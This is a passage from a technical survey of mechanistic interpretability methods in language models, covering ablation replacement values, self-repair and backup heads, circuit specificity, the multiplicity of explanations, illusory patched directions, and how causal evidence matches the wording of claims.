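Optimal ablation also singled out a few layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger version, as important for recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, whereas the usual method made many layers look slightly important. The usual method adds noise to the tokens that name the subject, then restores the original activations in a few layers to see how much of the right answer's probability comes back. With noise, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, restoring layers 30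 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while restoring groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, down from 7.0% with noise.

#### What optimal ablation leaves open

The case for optimal ablation is less clear for whole circuits. Optimal ablation of everything outside a circuit of 1,000 connections gave 62% less loss than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling. But the method fits a constant for every ablated part so that the circuit reproduces the model's outputs. A low loss therefore shows that the circuit can do the task when it receives suitable constants, but not that it does the task this way when the rest of the network is running. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may elicit a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a network with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity.

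They also argue that optimal ablation gives a more sensible assessment of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the original. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. They count this smaller gap in favour of their method because the original circuit came from a detailed study of the model and arguably contains the important parts. However, this assumes that the original circuit is good, which Miller and colleagues had given reasons to doubt.

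Optimal ablation doesn't settle the compiled case neutrally either. With a separate constant for each position, the constants could supply the position information, and the connection from the input would then appear dispensable. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing, but like mean ablation, it itself supplies constant information, so researchers who want to know where that information comes from would still need a different ablation.

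### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies show how much the choice of replacement matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) changed one setting at a time in a common method for finding circuits. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. One task was to complete sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both, divided by the number in at least one.

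Replacing the removed parts with values from an altered prompt instead of mean values reduced the circuit from 28 edges to 16, with an overlap of 0.571. Since 16/28 is 0.571, the smaller circuit must lie entirely within the larger one, which has 12 further edges. Both circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts.

Taking a separate mean for each token position, instead of one mean for all positions, was a less conspicuous change but had a bigger effect. The resulting circuit had 33 edges, and its overlap with the original 28 was only 0.298, which means the two circuits share 14 edges. If a paper reports only "mean ablation", readers can't tell which version it used.

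On a second task, subject-verb agreement, replacing removed parts with values from altered prompts instead of mean values hardly changed the circuit, with an overlap of 0.96. But both circuits were poor, disagreeing with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and their overlap was most erratic around 0.2. They recommend testing a range of replacements and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

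#### Scores that collapse

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports tests of circuits that kept about 70% of a model's parts. Two of them scored a perfect 1.00 under patching, but only 0.35 and 0.24 when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero. A third fell from 0.89 to −0.35. Its logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so it gave the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. Many scoring systems cut off negative values at zero, which would have hidden this reversal.

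The patching scores can still be correct. Zeroing the remaining 30% of the parts removes all the constant information they supply, and a circuit may need that information even if it handles everything that distinguishes one prompt from another. Together, the two scores show that the circuit depends on the rest of the network for something that doesn't vary between the two kinds of prompt.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which mean ablation was too mild to clearly distinguish attention heads linked to reasoning from heads in the base model. Mean ablation of either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The researchers used zero ablation instead, and interpreted a large drop only as evidence that the model can't do without the heads, not as a precise measure of what they contribute in normal use.

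#### An effect that comes and goes

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models copy rare tokens with a different mechanism from common ones. They used five Pythia models and a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges. The researchers wanted to know whether the edges unique to one group helped specifically with that group.

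With resampling, these edges helped their own group about 2 to 3 percentage points more than the other groups, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. With mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it was at most 1.2 points. Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage came from resampling, not from specialised computation.

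Their own numbers make this less certain. In the three largest models, the advantage under mean ablation was between 4.8 and 6.9 points, which is larger than under resampling. It was also larger relative to the spread of the results, even though it did not reach significance. Under zero ablation, those three models performed close to chance whichever edges the researchers added, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. What the comparison does establish is that the statistical conclusion changes with the replacement value. It doesn't tell us which of the conclusions is right. (Makou and colleagues' broader claim that the circuits are interchangeable also rests on other tests, including swapping activations between groups.)

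The choice between nodes and edges made a far bigger difference in this study. Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges common to all the circuits, then kept every outgoing edge of any part that had at least one edge in that set. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. Miller and colleagues found the reverse for the indirect-object circuit, where keeping only the circuit's own edges gave higher scores. The results probably differ because the extra edges in the indirect-object circuit work against the right answer on balance, while those in the copying circuits help. Researchers therefore can't correct for this choice by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

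#### The same name for two operations

Even "set this head to zero" can mean different things in code. The heads in a layer first compute separate vectors $z_1, \dots, z_H$, and the layer then combines them with a matrix called the output projection:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h z_h$$

Setting $z_h$ to zero removes the contribution of head $h$. An easy mistake is to zero a slice of the attention layer's final output instead. The output matrix has already mixed the heads together by then, so this removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of head $h$'s.

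*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two methods on a copying task. Their effects had almost no correlation across heads (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. One method is simply an error, not a way of answering a different question, but a reader couldn't detect the error from the words "zero ablation". The correct method ranked the heads very consistently, with a correlation of 0.974 between its results on two separate sets of prompts over all 144 heads. Ablating its top five heads also did more damage than ablating matched control heads.

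#### How common the problem is

We can't estimate from these studies how often the choice of ablation overturns findings, because they cover only a few tasks, mostly in models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and some of the researchers set out to look for instability. Many other papers use a single replacement value, so we don't know what their results would have been with another. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) is unusual in acknowledging this limitation. It reports a difference between two types of language model under zero ablation, but notes that the difference could in principle reverse under a gentler method, which the researchers did not test.

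More researchers now repeat their main experiments with a second replacement value, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and some conclusions hold with both values. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) selected attention heads that matter for processing less common languages, then tested the selection with mean ablation. When the researchers repeated the tests with zeros, removing the selected heads still damaged performance. Keeping only the selected heads gave less consistent results. In one model, a comparison set of heads did well when all the other heads were zeroed, even though removing that set did much less damage than removing the selected heads. The paper suggests that other heads may duplicate the work of the comparison set, or that zeroing the rest removed heads that were interfering.

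## If removing a part destroys a behaviour, has its mechanism been found?

If a model fails at a task after a researcher ablates (removes) one of its parts, the part might carry out the central step of the task, or it might supply something that every task needs, as a power cable does for a calculator. The opposite result is just as hard to interpret, because a model can lose an important part and still give the same answers.

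### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when researchers ablate the circuit. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and circuit faithfulness measures this. Both properties come in degrees and depend on the values used to replace the ablated parts. The complete network is always necessary and sufficient for whatever it does, so researchers also want a circuit to be small.

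Suppose a network's output is $\max(h_1, h_2)$, the larger of the activations of two parts, and both activations are 1. For activations of 0 and 1 this is the OR case from the previous section, and taking the smaller of the two gives the AND case:

| Experiment | Output of $\max(h_1, h_2)$ | Output of $\min(h_1, h_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run, both parts at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $h_1$ to 0 | 1 | 0 |
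| Set $h_2$ to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with both at 0, restore $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with both at 0, restore $h_2$ | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, either $h_1$ or $h_2$ is sufficient for the behaviour, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ablates one part at a time and keeps only the parts whose removal damages the behaviour will end up with an empty circuit. One who restores one part at a time will conclude that each is responsible for the whole behaviour. One who looks for the smallest sufficient circuit will report whichever part they try first. It takes several of these experiments together to show that either part is enough.

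Testing every combination is impossible in a real model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than $10^{43}$ subsets.

### Self-repair

When $h_1$ goes to 0 in this example, $h_2$ stays at 1. But in language models, other parts often change their output when one is ablated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

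They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer when converted straight into logits, ignoring any influence on later layers. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from a different prompt and run the rest of the network as usual. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since this ablation removes the direct contribution and may disrupt later layers too. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in late layers.

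The difference came from later layers. If a layer contributes $d$ directly and the contributions of later layers rise by $r$ when it is removed, the logit falls by only $d - r$. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

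DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so the repair can't be explained by that technique, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups. The repair was incomplete, since ablations still did some damage on average.

#### Cancellation without damage

A total effect smaller than the direct effect doesn't always mean that a backup has compensated for the ablated part. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even when nothing is ablated. They compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, while layers further apart mostly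 didn't oppose each other.

If two such contributions are equally long, the second layer undoes a fifth of what the first one wrote. Ablating the first layer also removes this cancellation, so, other things being equal, the output changes by only four fifths of the first layer's direct contribution, even though no other part has taken over its work. Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the first layer and found that the next layer adjusts its correction to the strength of what it receives.

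The late MLP blocks in the Chinchilla model might be doing something of this kind, since they push against the leading answer before ablation and push less strongly afterwards. Attention layer 20 is harder to explain this way, because its contribution grew after the ablation. Patrawala and colleagues did not find cancellation between neighbouring layers in two model families, including GPT-2, so it cannot account for the backups in GPT-2.

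### Searching for the backups

The best-documented backups are in the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Three name-mover heads contribute much of the signal for the right name, yet ablating all three lowers the model's average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name-movers that take over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name-movers are ablated. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

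Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be invisible to any method that scores parts one at a time in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when the main part is working and 0 when it isn't, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup:

$$\text{output} = q + (1-q)\,b$$

A third part, $n$, has the same activation as $b$ but affects nothing. While $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is, so ablating $b$ changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, as it is for $n$. Once $q = 0$, the output equals $b$, so the backup $b$ is indispensable, while $n$ still does nothing.

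Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore compares the two situations:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the model's output probabilities change.
2. Ablate the known main heads, here the three name-movers, all at once.
3. With those heads still ablated, ablate each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew.

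They tested the ranking on the eight known backups among 141 candidate heads. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance level. They repeated the test with four replacement values:

| Replacement value | Ablating one head at a time | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
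| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Noise with the head's usual mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The choice of replacement mattered more for single ablations than for the comparison between two states. Removing any three heads at random didn't work. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios for those that did about as much damage as the name-movers and lay at similar depths. Ablating these trios instead of the name-movers reduced the AUC to about 0.40.

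They also checked that the heads they found do the repair. They ablated the name-movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so those heads couldn't respond to the loss. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by a further 0.27, with a large spread, and holding the eight documented backups lowered it by a further 0.57.

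The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. Even a high AUC allows mistakes at the top when there are so few backups among so many heads. The documented list also isn't independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by looking at what changed after they ablated the name-movers. A simpler measure, which heads tend to be active along with the name-movers in the intact model, reached an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation, so real backups are easier to detect than the one in the proof.

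Evidence from other circuits is more limited. Gong and colleagues applied conditional co-ablation to repeated-text copying in eight other models. Adding the heads it selected improved the circuits more than adding random heads did, but it beat adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. Researchers also have to know the main heads before they can use the method.

Whether backups belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. They contribute little to how GPT-2 small usually picks a name, but a circuit has to include them to predict what will happen when someone disables the name-movers.

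### Parts that every task needs

Self-repair can make an important part look dispensable, but ablation can also make a part look more closely tied to a task than it is. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani measured the second effect in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

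They built and tested a circuit for each task and model as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%.
2. The parts that appeared in at least half of these per-prompt circuits became the task's circuit.
3. They set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.
4. As a control, they did the same with a random set of parts from outside the circuit, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks.

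The control is there because removing a tenth of a network will probably do harm whichever tenth it is. Li and Subramani define necessity as the damage beyond that:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with the circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

But a random set usually won't contain the parts that every task relies on, so they also tested specificity. For each task, they took the drop in accuracy from ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If the gap is near zero, the circuit matters no more to its own task than the circuits for unrelated tasks do.

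They scored parts with two methods. EAP-IG estimates the effect of replacing a part's activation with its activation on an altered prompt. It averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, much as integrated gradients does for tokens. RelP makes a similar estimate with modified rules for calculating the gradient. They applied each method to components (whole attention heads and MLP blocks) and to individual neurons inside MLP blocks.

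| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in percentage points, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in percentage points, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

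Component circuits were consistent, since mostly the same parts mattered from prompt to prompt, but they were barely specific. Even RelP's 5.4-point gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions, so the lack of specificity isn't an artefact of setting activations to zero.

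#### Why the circuits weren't specific

The component circuits for different tasks contained many of the same parts. The EAP-IG circuits for a pair of tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 would mean identical circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mainly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task.

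The addition circuit that EAP-IG found in Gemma 2 2B consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads, so "circuit" seems the wrong word for it. Ablating it would probably destroy any ability the model has. Only about two MLP blocks are left for the random control, so the control can't have matched the circuit in both size and type. This makes the necessity score for that model doubtful, but not the specificity gap, because the gap doesn't use the control.

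The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, also located the circuits in different places. For the same task and model, their component circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, which is lower than the overlap between the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani then split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts unique to one circuit. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared parts did the most damage. The exception was addition. Ablating the parts found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and about 25% on the other tasks, so some components in these models seem to be fairly specialised.

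#### Specific neurons that keep changing

Ablating the neurons in a task's circuit hurt that task far more than ablating the neurons in another task's circuit, but the task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt.

On the indirect-object task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that most prompts had in common also left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features made the right name far less likely. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher who kept only the common features would therefore have discarded the ones that select the name.

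Jack Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. That may be right for such similar tasks, but Li and Subramani found overlap even between addition and science questions, so shared parts alone aren't good evidence of a shared algorithm. They allow that these models may simply work by reusing parts, in which case the shared parts deserve study for their own sake. None of their tasks required a long answer or several steps, and larger models might have room for more specialised circuits.

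### Finding a fact and changing it

One practical reason to locate a mechanism is to change it. Several methods for editing facts first look for the weights that seem to store a fact, then modify them. Li and Subramani cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that the connection between locating a fact and editing it isn't straightforward, so the layer that matters most for recalling a fact may not be the best one to edit.

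A successful edit doesn't show where a model stored a fact. Suppose a model retrieves "Paris" in layer 6 when a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and passes it through the later layers unchanged. An engineer could make the model answer "Rome" by changing what layer 6 retrieves, or by training layer 12 to write "Rome" over whatever arrives whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. The second edit would work even though layer 12 never stored the fact. An edit to a layer that does store the fact can also fail, for example if a second layer stores the same fact, as in the network that takes the larger of two activations.

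If many tasks depend on the same MLP blocks, changing one of those blocks to correct a single fact may alter unrelated behaviour. Li and Subramani suggest this could follow from their results, but they didn't edit any models. They think their findings apply less to methods that adjust a direction in activation space rather than a whole component.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even if a circuit is small, necessary and specific, researchers still have to work out what its parts compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria lead to a single answer, using networks small enough to check the possibilities one by one.

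Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried both usual ways of explaining a network.

The first approach is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations, and found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

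The second approach is to start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. The test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value from another input, make the corresponding replacement in the network, and check that the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network's neurons.

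#### How one neuron gets two labels

A hand-built network for XOR shows where the extra interpretations come from:

$$h_1 = a + b \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; a+b-1) \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The first neuron's value is the number of inputs that are 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. To label the neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a cut-off above which it counts as "on". It computes OR if the cut-off is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5.

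In this case, we can use the rest of the network to choose between the labels. The second neuron uses the ReLU formula for AND. If we also label the first one AND, both gates are off when $a = b = 0$ and also when only $a$ is 1. The output differs between those two inputs, which the gates can't explain, so we have to reject the label. The label OR is consistent with the output, which is 1 when OR is on and AND is off. Méloux and colleagues applied a consistency check of this kind to their trained networks, and hundreds of interpretations per circuit passed it.

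Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates.

#### Are these really rival explanations?

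Some of the counts probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit with one superfluous connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. Running subnetworks on their own also tests only whether they are sufficient. By that test, $\max(h_1, h_2)$ also has two perfect one-part circuits, but they aren't competing accounts of the network. The network uses both parts, as ablating them separately and together shows. Many sufficient circuits may therefore be a sign of redundancy.

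The algorithm-first results are harder to dismiss because their mappings passed tests that intervened inside the network, and the two algorithms compute XOR through different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A pragmatist would say that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. This is reasonable as long as people using the explanation say which predictions they need, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

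Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in stricter criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving anything out. They also favour testing explanations against several kinds of evidence instead of a single score.

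Perhaps no criterion will be enough. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both.

The remaining objection is that tiny networks are unrepresentative. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers are only three neurons wide, however, so the result is weaker evidence about large networks than the full network's size suggests. In the experiments with small networks, wider networks had more explanations and networks with more to learn had fewer. Large language models are wider and also have more to learn, so these experiments don't settle whether they would have more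 explanations or fewer.

### Patching a path the model doesn't use

A search for a known algorithm can also find it in a part of the model that doesn't normally affect the output. Researchers can patch a direction in activation space by changing a particular combination of neurons and leaving everything else in place. Méloux and colleagues recount a debate that began when Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that this intervention can activate a dormant pathway, one that could influence the output but normally doesn't. An explanation based on that pathway would misrepresent how the model works.

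A network with three neurons is enough to produce the illusion. It receives a number $x$ and returns the same number:

$$p = x \qquad q = 0 \qquad r = x \qquad \text{output} = r + 2q$$

The neuron $p$ carries the input, but the output ignores it. The output would respond to $q$, but $q$ is always 0. The real path runs through $r$. Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run on $x = 5$:

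| What the researcher patches | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $r$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $p$ and $q$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the direction in which $p$ and $q$ rise together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher replaces the average of $p$ and $q$ and leaves their difference unchanged. The average is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so both neurons go up by 2. Raising $p$ has no effect, but raising $q$ to 2 increases the output by 4, to 5. The patch has the same effect as patching $r$, so by that test the direction appears to be where the network stores $x$.

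Replacing both $p$ and $q$ with their values from the other run leaves the output at 1, which exposes the illusion. Patching the direction only seemed to work because it gave $q$ a value that $q$ never takes on any input.

The debate concerned Distributed Alignment Search, a method that uses gradient descent to find directions that match the steps of an algorithm. If the search scores directions only by the resulting output, nothing in the score favours $r$ over the illusory direction. Wu and colleagues (2024) defended the method, arguing among other things that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal of the explanation resolves the dispute.

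That seems right for controlling the output, since patching the direction does turn a 1 into a 5. But the direction doesn't explain how the network normally gets from $x$ to its answer, because the output on every ordinary input comes from $r$ alone.

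## Which evidence supports which claim, and when are tokens or data enough?

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas example, completes "36+59=" with "95". Lindsey and colleagues traced this computation and found two parallel paths. One estimates the approximate size of the sum. The other computes the last digit, using features that respond to particular pairs of final digits, here a 6 and a 9. Later features combine the two results. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, for example, the answer is 95, because that is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

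When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This doesn't match the paths they had traced.

Four claims about this answer are progressively harder to establish:

1. The answer depends on the tokens "36" and "59".
2. Certain training examples shaped the model's ability to produce it.
3. The model needs certain internal parts to produce it.
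4. The model computes it by estimating the sum, finding the last digit and combining the two.

Anyone who can send prompts can test the first claim. Changing 36 to 37 should change the answer to 96, and a few dozen other changes would show how far the pattern extends. A model that carries the 1 would also pass, so this test can't show whether the model uses that method.

Supporting the second claim requires retraining the model without the examples, preferably with several random seeds, or an influence estimate that retraining has confirmed. Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished model, so their results don't address this claim. Guessing the training data from the mechanism would also be risky. The features for pairs of final digits were also active in texts that don't ask for a sum, such as journal references where the volume number helps to predict the year, so arithmetic exercises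 are not the only texts that could have trained them.

To support the third claim, researchers have to show that ablating the parts does more damage than ablating matched random parts. The kind of damage matters too. If they remove only the last-digit features, the model should still give a number of about the right size, but often with the wrong last digit. If it stops producing numbers altogether, it has probably lost something more general.

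The fourth claim needs an experiment in which rival procedures predict different answers. Suppose a researcher leaves the prompt alone but replaces the activations for the final digits 6 and 9 with those for 2 and 3. These digits also give a sum ending in 5, but there is nothing to carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit should still answer 95, while a model that carries should answer 85. (This assumes that the researcher can change the last-digit path without disturbing the estimate.)

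### What the substitute model leaves uncertain

The features in this account come from a replacement model, not from Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the output of the original model's MLP blocks using features that are easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.

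The replacement model only approximates the original, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues add error nodes that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and part of the addition could take place in them. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. The graph can therefore include the information a head moved from "36" to the end of the prompt, but it can't show why the head attended to "36".

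A more serious possibility is that a path with several steps exists in the replacement model but not in the original. Lindsey and colleagues call this mechanistic unfaithfulness and test for it by intervening on the original model. But their technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Changes in the model's final output are much better evidence, and the researchers give them the most weight. They also chose their labels and feature groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

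They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. So we have good evidence that the two paths exist, but much less about how much of the model's arithmetic they account for.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general way to match claims to evidence. It uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Here $y$ is whether the model refuses, and $h$ is an internal representation, such as the activations of one layer. The notation $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that a researcher sets $h$ to the value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the model run.

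| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is $p(y \mid h)$ different from $p(y)$? | One can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Is $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ different from $p(y)$? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it works the same way on new kinds of prompt |
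| Counterfactual | On the prompt $x_0$, where the model complied, would it have refused if $h$ had been $\tilde h$? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung isn't enough for a claim on the next. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent language and influence both $h$ and the refusal. A probe could then predict refusals from $h$ very accurately even if $h$ had no effect on them. To find out whether $h$ affects refusals, a researcher has to change $h$ and see whether the refusals change.

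Evidence from the right rung can still fit more than one explanation. Joshi and colleagues call the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish an equivalence class, and they ask researchers to report it. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but if two circuits would each produce the behaviour, a successful experiment on one doesn't rule out the other. Similarly, if adding a vector to the activations makes a model more polite, the vector gives researchers some control over politeness, but it may mix several concepts or work through a path the model doesn't normally use.

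#### Where the ladder helps less

The ladder classifies experiments by their logic, not by whether they examine the inside or the outside of a model. Editing a prompt and patching an activation are both interventions, so moving to a higher rung doesn't by itself reveal more about the mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about what counts as an intervention. They list changes to the prompt as interventions, but they classify the evidence from token attribution as associational, even when the scores are computed by removing a token and measuring how much the output changes. Those scores seem to be interventional evidence, since removing a token changes the prompt.

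Joshi and colleagues also seem too pessimistic about counterfactuals for some questions. They say that ordinary patching lacks the structural model that a counterfactual requires. But for a question about one exact activation value, the network itself can serve as that model, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same parameters and the same random choices in sampling, and change only that activation. In medicine, nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug, so a counterfactual needs a model of everything that stayed the same. Their objection does apply to questions about concepts. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" doesn't specify which activations should change and which should stay as they are.

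#### How often the wording goes too far

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. In a typical case, researchers ran a patching experiment, which is an intervention, and described it as finding what a part "encodes" or as finding "the circuit".

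The figure depends a good deal on how one reads words like "encodes", which many researchers use loosely to mean that a probe can recover the information. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the claims that rested only on such conventional wording, the share fell to 47.0%. Language models did the classification with limited human checking, and the models agreed only moderately about the size of the gaps. Joshi and colleagues stress that the count concerns language and doesn't show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

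### The case for stopping at behaviour

Many practical questions are about outputs. A developer who wants to know whether renaming a variable will stop a model from making a mistake can rename it and run the model several times. Predicting the result from an account of the internal steps would be less direct, and the account could be wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue more broadly that interpretability researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical test tasks that bear on an ultimate goal, not by internal measures. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the goal only if that success rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail later.

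Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, show how far one can get by editing prompts. Their pipeline, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works as follows:

1. They collect 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second language model looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour.
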